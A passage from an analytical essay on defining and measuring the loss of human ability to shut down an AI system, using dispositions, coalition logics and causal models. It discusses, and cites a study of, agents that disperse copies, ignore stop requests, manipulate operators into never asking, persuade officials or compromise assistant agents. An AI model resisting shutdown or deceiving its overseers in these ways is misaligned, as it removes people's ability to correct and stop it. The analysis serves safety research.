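Finks can also help the actor. Lewis describes things that lack a disposition but would gain it when tested, such as a sturdy glass that a blow makes fragile just in time for it to break. Similarly, a government might have no legal power over data centres until it declares an emergency, which would give it full power. If the attempt includes the declaration and the government would gain the power before the deadline, it makes little sense to count the ability as lost. The permitted means *M* should therefore include those the actor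 would acquire during the attempt as well as those it has at the start.

### Obstacles that leave the off-switch working

Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down*, describes another way for a test to fail. Someone who has taken the drug dimercaprol may survive a dose of arsenic because the drug blocks the poison's effect. Bird calls such things antidotes, and other philosophers, following Mark Johnston, call them masks. A fink has to remove the poison's power after the test begins, whereas an antidote leaves that power intact and can be in place long beforehand. Lewis's repair doesn't help with antidotes, because it only guarantees that the poison keeps its chemistry, which the arsenic does here. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, examines why the repaired analysis inherits the problem.

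For shutdown, masks are probably the more common worry. Engineers may test a stop command on an isolated copy of the system and find that it works every time. In deployment, a firewall might block the same command, or a backup system might restart the copy a minute after it stops. The copy would still have the disposition to stop on command. The engineers' test gives them useful information about that disposition, but much less about whether anyone could shut the agent down.

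A shutdown definition has to ask whether an attempt would succeed against the obstacles it would actually meet, including those nobody has thought of, and the estimate of *P* has to allow for them. Bird explains why making an exception for interference fails in the case of poisons. A description such as "kills anyone who has taken no antidote" must list every antidote to every poison, and nobody knows the whole list. Even a complete list would give odd results. A person who has taken dimercaprol and is then bitten by a cobra will die, but the amended description can't explain the death, because the victim had taken an antidote to *some* poison. An exception for interference would be even worse in a shutdown definition, since nearly every hopeless attempt would succeed if nothing interfered with it.

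### A plan that exists and a plan that someone would find

The remark that someone always "could" type out the code of a safe AI, from the discussion of Kokotajlo's point of no return, is true in one sense: some sequence of keystrokes would produce the code, and people are physically able to type it. In the same sense, the government in the invented case could destroy the two missing disks today by sending someone to the right shelf in the right building. Logicians who study what groups can achieve have worked out exactly how this sense of "could" differs from a more useful one.

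Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, began with groups whose members know the state of play. In Pauly's models, all players act at the same time, and their combined actions determine what happens next. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes if its members can guarantee one of those outcomes, whatever the other players do. This requires more than the outcomes being possible, and it gives the right result for Kenny's puzzle about a pack of cards. People can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but they cannot pick a red one on request, or a black one. In Pauly's terms, they are effective for the set containing both colours, but not for either colour alone.

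An analyst can treat the AI agent as one of the other players. A coalition that is effective for "no copy runs" then has a plan that works against every possible response by the agent, including dispersal, so finks need no separate treatment. Alternating-time temporal logic, developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, extends the idea from one round to many, as a real shutdown would require. *Constructive Knowledge* summarises the logic's central operator as meaning that a group has a joint strategy to make something true no matter what the other agents do. It adds that the logic covers only agents with perfect information about the current state of the world, and that such agents are rare. With perfect information, the remark about typing in the right program would be literally true, because the group would have a strategy for doing so.

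Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use the example of a traveller to show what goes wrong without perfect information. The traveller reaches a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and the sign doesn't show which is which. They distinguish three statements about the traveller, which also apply to the missing disks.

- A strategy exists. One of the roads leads to prosperity, and one search would lead straight to the disks.
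- The actor knows that a strategy exists. The traveller has read the sign, and the government knows that the disks must be somewhere.
- The actor knows how. One particular course of action would work in every situation that the actor cannot tell apart from the real one.

The traveller satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third, since neither "left" nor "right" works in both situations the traveller might be in. Logicians call a strategy uniform if it never requires an actor to behave differently in situations that look the same (*A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, 2020). For every place where the disks might be, some search would find them, but it doesn't follow that a single search would find them wherever they are.

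Ignorance does not always prevent success. When Naumov and Tao relabel the roads so that "left" leads to prosperity from both situations, the traveller knows how to get there without knowing where the journey began. Similarly, a cloud company that does not know which racks in a building are running the agent can cut the power to the whole building. This costs more than cutting the power to only those racks, so a low cost ceiling *C* could rule it out.

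Groups add a difficulty because their members know different things. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, three people vote on which way to go, and any two can outvote the third. One pair has enough votes to reach the goal but is too unsure of its position to tell which way to vote. Another pair is also unsure of its position, but the same vote works wherever it might be, so it knows how to reach the goal. A group that controls enough switches to shut a system down may therefore still not know how to do it.

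Naumov and Tao assume that a coalition knows everything its members would know if they pooled their information. That is reasonable for a team in one room, but three rival cloud companies on the first night of an emergency may be unable to share billing records, and each may hesitate to act before it is sure that the others will. Naumov and Tao mention the Two Generals' Problem, in which two allies with an unreliable line of communication can never both be certain that they will attack together. An analyst who assumes pooled knowledge should check that the companies could pool it before the deadline.

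### Which repair a shutdown definition needs

Mandelkern and colleagues offer the most useful replacement for the conditional analysis. On their account, which they call the act conditional analysis, someone can do a thing if there is some practically available action such that, if they tried that action, they would do the thing. For shutdown, this becomes:

> Actor *A* can shut the system down if at least one course of action practically available to *A* would meet the success condition if *A* tried it. *A* has lost the ability if none of them would.

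The second sentence is a claim about every available plan, so the failure of one imagined attempt doesn't show that the ability is lost. If the cloud companies act at noon and the raid follows at five, for example, the attempt may fail even though a plan that targeted all 38 running copies at once might have worked. The hypothetical attempt in the definition should therefore be the best one that the actor could reasonably choose, and *P* should be the probability that it succeeds.

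An action that would shut a system down need not look like a shutdown. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss David, who can breathe normally for five minutes by working on a paper, but not by trying to, because concentrating on his breathing disturbs it. Similarly, data centre staff might stop a watchful AI agent by replacing old machines on the usual schedule, whereas announcing a shutdown would prompt it to escape.

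The requirement that an action be practically available handles cases where someone doesn't know which action would work. Mandelkern and colleagues develop an example from Timothy Williamson into a case where a plane is in a steep descent. One of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie, who has no idea which button it is, answers "I can!" The crew could justifiably be angry. Pressing button seven, the one for the autopilot, would save them, but that action isn't practically available to Lizzie because she doesn't know it would work.

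There is also an objective reading, on which a bystander with the wiring diagram could truthfully say that Lizzie can do it by pressing seven. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) similarly distinguishes between a strategy that wins from the actual situation and one that the group knows will win. A definition meant to guide a response needs the stricter reading, on which Lizzie cannot do it. Otherwise the government would count as able to destroy the disks as long as they were on some shelf that a police officer could reach.

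The actor can learn some of what it needs to know along the way. If Lizzie had time to press all hundred buttons and the wrong ones did nothing, she would know how to turn on the autopilot. Searching is a course of action, so whether ignorance destroys an ability depends on the deadline and on what a wrong guess would do. The government may know how to find the disks if it has a year and a tolerant public, but it probably doesn't if it has only a week. Extra time may not help if a botched search would warn an accomplice to move the disks.

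The looser reading still helps diagnose why a shutdown team would fail. Mandelkern and colleagues compare Susie with Smith, an expert darts player, when both have unwittingly picked up darts that are slightly too heavy. Smith could hit the bullseye if he knew to allow for the extra weight, but Susie would miss even if someone told her about it. A shutdown team like Smith needs information, such as an inventory of the system's copies or a tip-off. A team like Susie needs training and better tools, and if no amount of either would be enough, prevention is the only option left.

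One drawback of the repair is that what counts as available shifts with context. In another of the examples, John turns down a dinner invitation, saying he can't come because he is going to a movie. His friend points out that he could skip the movie, and both seem to be right. Officials talk like John when they say they can't switch a system off because hospitals rely on it. They may be describing a commitment they could revise as if it were an inability. The remedy is to list commitments explicitly under *M* and *C*, so that readers can see which plans the analyst removed and put them back.

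Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, raise a more basic objection. Accounts like this one assume that people can perform simple actions such as pressing a button, so they explain one ability in terms of others. Kearl and Wallace conclude that probably no conditional approach will explain what ability is. A risk analyst doesn't need such an explanation, because the aim is to work out whether particular people could stop a particular system, starting from things they can certainly do. But someone has to check that those people can still do those things. If the agent has locked the engineers out of their accounts, they can't log in, and any plan that begins with logging in will fail.

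Accounting for what the players know also makes the question harder to compute. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) cites a long-standing result that, when players remember everything they have seen and each sees only part of the game, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a team has a joint winning strategy. A deadline removes this obstacle in principle, which is one more reason for a definition to include one, as the published definitions do not. In a finite model with a fixed number of moves, there are only finitely many plans, so a computer could check them all, although there may be far too many to check in practice.

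The oddest consequence is that people can lose and regain the ability to shut down an AI system without any change in the system or in anyone's equipment. If the only employee who knows where the two disks are retires without telling anyone, the government may lose the ability to permanently shut down the agent. If an assessor then works out the location but tells no one, the government still lacks that ability, though the assessor can restore it with one phone call.

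## How can the hypothetical attempt be written as a causal model?

To calculate whether an attempt would succeed, an analyst must express "if someone tried" mathematically. The standard tool is a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives each one an equation that determines its value from other variables and chance. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), deletes the equation for *X*, sets *X* to *x*, and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that *X* equals *x*. If a building's emergency lights are on, the mains supply has probably failed, but a caretaker who switches them on to test them doesn't make a power cut any more likely.

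Interventions also avoid the backtracking problem, because deleting the equation for an attempt disconnects the attempt from its usual causes, such as earlier warnings and investigations.

### A request and a response

Carey and Everitt (2023) use models of this kind in *Human Control* to study a single shutdown request. Their "shutdown problem" has five main variables, each of which can affect the ones after it.

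- *D*₁ is what the AI system does before the request.
- *H* is the human's request. *H* = 0 means "shut down", and *H* = 1 means that the human lets the system carry on.
- *D*₂ is what the system does in response.
- *S* records whether the system has shut down. *S* = 0 only if it has stopped along with any subagents, which are other agents that it created.
- *U*, the human's utility, measures how well things turn out for the human, with zero as a neutral level.

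The two decisions have no equations until the analyst specifies the system's policy, the rule by which it acts. Carey and Everitt keep the response separate from the shutdown because a system might agree to stop but be unable to because it had already created copies that don't follow orders. Or someone might cut the power, in which case *S* = 0 whatever the system decided.

They call a policy obedient if

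> *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

In words, if someone set the request to "shut down", the system would certainly shut down. This condition has the form of a counterfactual definition of shutdown ability, with the request as the hypothetical attempt and the threshold *p* set to 1. An analyst who can accept some risk of failure would choose a lower *p* and say that people have lost the ability to shut the system down when *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) < *p*.

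### A system that nobody asks to stop

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience, which looks only at requests that people actually make:

> *P*(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0

A policy passes this test if there is no chance that someone asks for a shutdown and the system keeps running. Suppose the agent in the invented case of the 40 copies would ignore an order to stop, but sends the cloud companies such reassuring reports that nobody ever gives one. Then *H* = 1 every time, so the probability of a refused request is zero and the agent passes. Under do(*H* = 0), the order arrives regardless of the reports. The agent ignores it, so the probability of shutdown is 0 and the agent fails the strong test, which requires 1.

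*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a reason to expect such behaviour. In Thornley's model, a system can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it, and each choice gives a different probability of a press. Thornley proves that a system that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press if its preferences meet certain conditions. More patient systems will give up more to do so. The system therefore partly determines which requests people actually make, which is a good reason not to rely on those requests as a test.

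The same distinction separates two design proposals. Utility indifference gives the system a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives, so that it gains nothing by influencing the request. Carey and Everitt prove that, under some strong assumptions, this produces the weak kind of obedience. But the system doesn't prepare for an order to stop, so it may create subagents that won't obey one. A later proposal, causal indifference, scores each policy by how it would perform under both do(*H* = 1) and do(*H* = 0), however unlikely the order is. Under milder assumptions about what the system can do, this produces the strong kind of obedience, because the system has to keep itself able to stop. It still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

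Experimenters can approximate do(*H* = 0) with real models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents and developers working on software tasks, inserted a stop request at a random point, and recorded how a model responded. Because the experimenters decided when to ask, no model could avoid the request through its earlier actions. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. No model complied every time, so none was obedient in Carey and Everitt's strict sense.

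These figures measure the response, *D*₂, not *S*. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model's reply agreeing to terminate does not prove that it will shut down and stay off. They also concede that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

That concession also applies to the strong test. An agent might persuade everyone not to ask it to stop, even though it would stop at once if anyone did. It would obey perfectly under do(*H* = 0) but run for ever in practice.

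### Vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt deal with this by adding a condition on the human. A human is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the system run has a worse expected result than shutting it down:

> If E[*U* | information] < E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> | information], then *H* = 0.

E stands for the expected value, and *U*<sub>*S*=0</sub> is the utility under an intervention that shuts the system down. Vigilant people may ask for shutdown more often than they need to, and someone who always asks is vigilant. The calculation uses the system's actual policy, not what the human believes about it. An official who believes false reports therefore isn't vigilant, however sensibly they act on them, and an agent that sends such reports doesn't ensure vigilance. The manipulator that would refuse an order also fails to ensure vigilance, so the weak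 test of obedience is the only one of Carey and Everitt's requirements it meets.

Another loophole is that a system can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the 40-copy agent took over ambulance dispatch in a large city. Even if it were perfectly obedient, a vigilant official might be right not to ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore also require caution, E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0, which means that shutdown must not be expected to leave the human below the neutral level. Caution serves part of the same purpose as the cost ceiling *C*, but it is less strict because it constrains an average. A small chance of a disastrous shutdown could still be allowed if the other outcomes were good enough.

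A policy that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructable. They prove that it cannot be expected to leave the human worse off than neutral. The proof sorts everything the human might observe into two groups:

- Sometimes shutting down is better than carrying on. A vigilant human then asks, an obedient system stops, and the human gets exactly the value of a shutdown.
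- Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down, so the human can expect at least the value of a shutdown.

Averaging over both groups gives

> E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0

where the last step is the condition of caution.

Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot whose user is equally likely to gain or lose one unit of utility from further conversation. Ending the conversation gives zero utility. A chatbot that does as it is told and doesn't manipulate the user stops in the bad case and continues in the good one, so the user gains half a unit on average. A second chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what suits them, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so its users also gain half a unit on average, even though it disobeys all of them. Carey and Everitt call both chatbots shutdown aligned, meaning that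 they shut down when they should. Only the first is under anyone's control, but the two can't be told apart by their users' welfare.

Carey and Everitt consider a given set of changes in what the human wants and how they act on it. They call a policy non-obstructive if, after each change, the human would do at least as well under the policy as with a shutdown. If users of the second chatbot came to care only about being obeyed, they would be better off with it switched off, so its policy is obstructive.

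Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant. The proof also shows why obedience has to cover requests that nobody makes. If a system would disobey in some situation, one can imagine a human who asks it to shut down in exactly that situation and loses an enormous amount when it carries on. The theorem does not involve caution. An indispensable system can be non-obstructive because keeping it running is better than stopping it.

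Shutdown instructability doesn't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not object if the benefits outweigh the harms overall. But the extra computing power might make the system harder to stop next year, so an analyst would have to repeat the assessment for a later *t*.

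### A property of a system and a person

Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human, so an agent has it only relative to a particular human and interaction. An engineer might see signs of danger in a log that a hospital manager would miss. The same agent, with the same behavior, would then ensure the engineer's vigilance but not the manager's. Calling a system shutdown instructable without specifying the human and the interaction is therefore as incomplete as saying it "can be shut down" without specifying an actor *A* and information *I*.

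Obedience also depends on who is asking. Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to check whether a request came from a trusted operator. When they removed this check, the share of non-compliant responses on one set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly published model, and from zero to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The opposite failure also occurred when the experimenters hid a stop request in files and data that the agent read during its work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such cases. A saboteur can shut down an agent that obeys everyone as easily as its owners can. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such differences by defining the problem relative to specified circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations.

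Of the three conditions, obedience is the easiest to use in a definition of lost shutdown ability. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and Carey and Everitt admit that if engineers could write that down, they could build a system to maximise it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes altering a system's goal so that it accepts shutdown, also secures only obedience directly and leaves the other two conditions to the original goal. Obedience needs no theory of what people value, but it still needs a definition of shutdown, which Carey and Everitt warn is harder to give for a system that has passed its work to other agents.

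### Why a good record can mislead

The difference between observing and intervening also affects what analysts can conclude from past shutdown attempts. Suppose that 70 per cent of AI systems are weak and 30 per cent are strong. Attempts to shut down a system succeed 95 per cent of the time if it is weak and 20 per cent if it is strong. People have tried to shut down 50 per cent of the weak systems but only 5 per cent of the strong ones, perhaps because strong systems are better at looking harmless, or because people avoid attempts they expect to fail. For 10,000 systems, the numbers are as follows.

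| | Weak | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Challenged | 3,500 | 150 | 3,650 |
| Successful attempts | 3,325 | 30 | 3,355 |
| Never challenged | 3,500 | 2,850 | 6,350 |
| Never challenged, but an attempt would succeed | 3,325 | 570 | 3,895 |

Anyone who looks only at the record sees 3,355 successes in 3,650 attempts, a rate of about 0.92. But only 4 per cent of those attempts were against strong systems, which make up 30 per cent of the total. If someone instead picked a system at random and made an attempt whatever its type, the probability of success would be

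> *P*(success | do(attempt)) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.725

The success rate is lower still among the 6,350 systems that nobody has challenged, because 45 per cent of those systems are strong. An attempt would succeed against 3,895 of them, or about 0.61.

A counterfactual definition depends on what would happen under an intervention. For a randomly chosen system about which the analyst knows nothing else, the right probability is therefore 0.725, not the 0.92 from the record. Usually, though, the analyst is asking about a system that nobody has yet tried to shut down. The right probability is then 0.61, which is also a probability under an intervention but takes into account that the lack of any attempt is evidence of the system's strength. If *p* is 0.7, an analyst who used either of the higher figures for such a system would conclude that people could still shut it down, when they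 had actually lost the ability.

Even 0.61 is only an average over the weak systems in the example, which have a 95 per cent chance of being stopped, and the strong ones, which have a 20 per cent chance. Judging by the average, with *p* at 0.5, we would conclude that people can shut down an unchallenged system, but they have already lost that ability for 45 per cent of such systems. An inspection that revealed a system's type would therefore be far more useful than a longer record of attempts against other systems.

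If the record included each system's type, an analyst could correct for the imbalance by weighting the two success rates by the right shares, as the calculation above does. Without the types, the 0.92 gives no clue to how misleading it is. Attempts against randomly chosen systems would reveal the 0.725, and the analyst could then work out the figure for unchallenged systems by removing the successes already on record:

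> (0.725 − 0.3355) ÷ 0.635 ≈ 0.61

Here 0.3355 is the share of all systems that people challenged successfully, and 0.635 is the share that they never challenged. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, warns that data sometimes cannot settle, even in principle, questions that combine what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Data can settle this question, but only if someone challenges AI systems chosen at random.

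### Who intervenes, and how the system reacts

An intervention in a causal model sets a variable to a value whether or not anyone could bring that value about in practice. The intervention do(*S* = 0) would therefore "shut down" any system, including one that nobody could stop. Caution relies on this intervention, so a system can be cautious even if nobody can stop it. The intervention do(*H* = 0) assumes less, but it still assumes that the order is sent, even if nobody has the authority, the password or the courage to send it.

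Carey and Everitt's model doesn't represent who could carry out the intervention. To use it for a real case, an analyst would have to intervene on an action that a particular actor could take. In the invented case, that might be the government's first phone call, with the other equations determining how the cloud companies respond.

The model also has only one kind of request. It can represent a finkish agent, which disperses as soon as anyone asks it to stop, because *D*₂ comes after *H* and may include making new copies. But it can't represent an agent whose response depends on the kind of attempt, such as one that hides from a police raid, ignores an email and can't resist a power cut. The kind of attempt matters even for current AI models. In the recorded developers' sessions, Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain instructions to stop, three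 times its average of 6.1 per cent across all the kinds of request they tried.

In the worked example, there could be a similar difference behind the 20 per cent success rate against strong systems. Suppose that half of the past attempts against them were announced shutdowns, which worked 5 per cent of the time, and half were sudden power cuts, which worked 35 per cent of the time. Suppose also that both methods work equally well against weak systems. An actor that can cut the power then has a 0.77 chance of stopping a randomly chosen system, while one that can only announce a shutdown has a 0.68 chance. If *p* is 0.7, the first actor has the ability and the second has lost it, even though the average attempt has a 0.725 chance of success. *H* therefore needs a separate value for each plan, and *P* should again describe the best one.

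An intervention on *H* also leaves the system's policy unchanged, which is reasonable for a single surprise attempt. But if governments challenged AI systems every week, the surviving systems could learn which methods to expect, and power cuts might soon work no better than announcements. The analyst could then no longer treat the old success rates as fixed, and would have to model the system as an opponent that chooses its policy in response to the government's plans, as the logics of coalitions do.

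## Who is supposed to make the attempt?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Martin reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government wanted access restricted but had to rely on Anthropic, which had the controls and did not want to use them.

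Whether an attempt would succeed therefore depends on who belongs to the actor *A*. An assessor assumes that every party in *A* will cooperate, but has to predict whether parties outside it will. To compare actors in the invented case of the 40 copies, suppose that *p* is 50 per cent and that *S* requires that no copy be running a month from now.

### The operator and the developer

The narrowest choice is the operator on duty, such as an engineer at one of the three cloud companies who sees an alarm. This is the right actor if a system copies itself within minutes, because nobody else can start a shutdown in time.

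However, assuming that the operator would be determined is a large assumption. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes a man who fell on a station escalator near Boston in February 2026 and was trapped by his shirt. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Trained people hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing when their approach becomes unstable, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

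An operator may also lack permission. In American chemical plants, federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, while the worker best placed to notice a danger has only the right to refuse dangerous work. In the invented case, the engineer can stop perhaps ten copies, so under the formula the engineer has "lost" an ability that no engineer ever had. "Lacks" would be a better word than "lost" for small actors.

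METR chose a larger actor, a company that makes the shutdown a high priority. A developer usually knows its own system best, and its managers can overrule a team that objects. But stopping costs money, and a company that stops may fall behind. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each AI company can slow its own pace but not its rivals'.

A developer may not know that the system is its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

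The developer of the 40-copy agent can close its own services, but the copies have their own weights and run on other companies' machines. The developer can ask the three cloud companies for help, and they would probably give it. Nobody in the uncooperative country has to respond, so if the developer is the one who must make the attempt, the ability to shut down the agent is lost.

### States, rivals and coalitions

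A state is the smallest actor that can compel companies, and the officials who read risk assessments usually work for one. The order to Anthropic shows how quickly a state can use that power when a company complies, but also that an assessor who chooses this actor assumes a lot about the law. The government did not publish the order or state its legal basis, and Anthropic disputed the need for it. Perez finds no American law specific to AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

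A state must also keep wanting the shutdown. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), public access was due to return after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, so the government changed its decision without having lost any ability to shut the model down. If *S* requires a year without a running copy, the government has to keep its order in place for a year.

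In the invented case, the home government still has the ability to shut the system down, because its break-in has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the eight copies abroad. The uncooperative government could seize those eight servers in an afternoon but has no authority over the companies that run the other 30.

A state might also act against a rival's system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage foreign AI projects that threaten their security, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they think this would be relatively easy. The best reason to choose a rival state as the actor is that it doesn't need anyone's consent. If an AI system had won over its developer and the developer's government, a rival might be the only party still willing to stop it.

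A saboteur has to be able to see its target, however. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage works only if security at AI projects is strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. Projects are easy to find now because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. The target might also retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to communicate clearly how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities, presumably because sabotage could start a war or kill bystanders.

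The 40-copy agent would be a harder target than a single training project because it runs in at least four places. Suppose a rival has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the copies at each cloud company and the same chance on the rented servers. If the four results are independent, the rival has only a 24 per cent chance of stopping every copy, so it lacks the ability to shut down the agent.

Anyone planning a treaty would naturally choose a coalition of states as the actor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving current safe applications available. Choosing a coalition as the actor means assuming that its members have finished bargaining and will keep their promises when stopping becomes expensive.

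In the invented case, the coalition's membership matters more than its size. A hundred governments without the uncooperative one would still have to break into the eight servers, so they might do little better than the home government alone. If the home government and the uncooperative one agreed, they could stop all 38 running copies within days.

### All of humanity

The largest possible actor is all of humanity in agreement, as in Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence. In the invented case, humanity would almost certainly shut the system down within a month.

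The best reason to assume unanimity is that it isolates physical impossibility. A larger group can carry out any plan that a smaller group within it could, so *P* is at least as high for all of humanity as for any other human actor. If everyone together would fail, no treaty or election can restore the ability. Assuming unanimity also means that the answer doesn't depend on who is in government. Engineers can study how fast a system copies itself or whether it would survive a power cut, but nobody can reliably forecast what every government will want in five years.

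Critics answer that people may lose control because institutions become captive or groups fail to coordinate, and that assuming unanimity rules out both possibilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no, rather than AI taking it from them. If one ministry after another let an AI system make its decisions, a definition that assumes unanimity would count the ability to shut it down as intact as long as a sudden agreement could take those decisions back.

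### Soft and hard points of no return

In an online essay, Alfour distinguishes two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

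One reader gave a small example of the attachment Alfour has in mind. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. OpenAI could have left the model off, so by a test of physical possibility it had not lost the ability to shut the model down.

Alfour also describes the soft point as the moment when people could in theory turn AI systems off but not enough geopolitical will remains to do it. A reader objected that political will fluctuates, so it is unclear why its absence should count as a point of *no return*. The reader suggested several ways it might come back. For example, mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power, or China's leader might decide that the technology had to be stopped and commit the country to stopping it.

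Alfour replied that the essay had expressed the idea badly. The soft point comes when "everything is so captive" that no independent will to govern remains, not just when nobody happens to want regulation.

In the formula, the objection describes a *P* that falls below *p* for today's governments but may rise again at a later *t*, whereas Alfour means a *P* that stays below *p* from then on. This distinction answers the objection but makes the concept harder to apply, because a temporary loss of will looks the same as a permanent one until it ends. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties still had money and information that did not come through the AI systems they might want to stop, it would be too early to say that the soft point had passed.

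Critch and Krueger noticed a related gap in their own framework. They set aside the case in which humanity could always prevent its extinction but never does. They call AI that leads to this outcome "extinctive" and the extinction "somehow willful", and they say this case may be a very important consideration.

One of their reasons for setting it aside is that people need suitable air, water, food and temperatures, so a system that unstoppably transformed the Earth would probably also make it uninhabitable for them. Few systems would then fall between the two categories. That argument applies only to systems whose effects humanity can no longer stop, not to a system that people could switch off on any day but never do. Under the unanimity assumption, people could remain able to shut that system down until the last of them died.

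An assessor can calculate *P* once for each approach instead of choosing between them. In the invented case, *P* might be 98 per cent if all of humanity agreed to make the attempt. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that the home government, as it is, would order the break-in. Its chance of stopping the eight copies abroad is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. The gap between 98 and 14 per cent suggests that politics is the main obstacle. If both figures were close to zero, better politics would not help.

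### What "determined" assumes

The word "determined" can obscure as much as assuming unanimity does. In a separate discussion, Alfour suggests that people who disagree about what humanity will do should ask whether they mean it is unwilling or unable. If an AI system can persuade people, unwillingness and inability are hard to tell apart.

Suppose the 40-copy agent has convinced the responsible minister that it is harmless, and the minister refuses to order the break-in. If "determined" means that the minister gives the order anyway, people still count as able to shut the agent down, even if its persuasion protects it perfectly. But if every refusal counts as inability, people have also lost the ability to shut down any useful system they have good reasons to keep.

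A sensible compromise is to ask what the minister would do with accurate information. If the minister would then give the order, the agent has blocked the shutdown much as it might by changing a password, so the refusal should count as inability. If the minister would still refuse, the refusal should count as unwillingness. Deception is a realistic worry. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence behind a decision to stop it. In exercises where AI models tried to undermine human oversight, they succeeded partly because the evaluators became inattentive and trusting.

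The assessor should also assume that whoever makes the attempt is determined at the start, but not that they will stay determined. If the minister orders the break-in on Monday and the agent talks the minister out of it on Thursday, the attempt has failed, and *P* should include the chance of that happening.

The test gives an awkward result when a system changes what people want without deceiving them. A minister who has become attached to the agent might refuse to shut it down even with all the facts. Chin and colleagues would classify this case differently, because they say control requires the ability to set goals and change them later. By that standard, a well-informed minister who can no longer give up the goal of keeping the agent running has lost control. They also say a group has lost control if its members cannot come together to choose goals. This supports the critics of unanimity,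 because it treats a failure to coordinate as a loss of control for the group even if each member could still act alone.

A determined actor may also need help from other AI systems. Hugging Face used AI agents alongside its security team to stop the July intrusion, and a government looking for hidden copies would probably use them too. But the government's agents might run on the same model as the agent they were looking for, or receive messages from it. Before the intrusion, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

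Suppose that the break-in has a 70 per cent chance of success with loyal AI assistants, 40 per cent with none and 10 per cent with compromised ones. If *q* is the probability that the assistants are compromised, using them gives

> *P* = 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.7 − 0.6*q*

Using the AI assistants is better than working without AI as long as *q* is below one half, but *P* falls below the 50 per cent threshold once *q* exceeds one third. If *q* is 0.4, for example, the government's best plan is to use assistants that it has good reason to distrust, and that plan has only a 46 per cent chance of success. An assessor who assumes that the assistants are loyal will conclude that the government can still shut the system down when it has already lost that ability.

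### Who can carry out the decision

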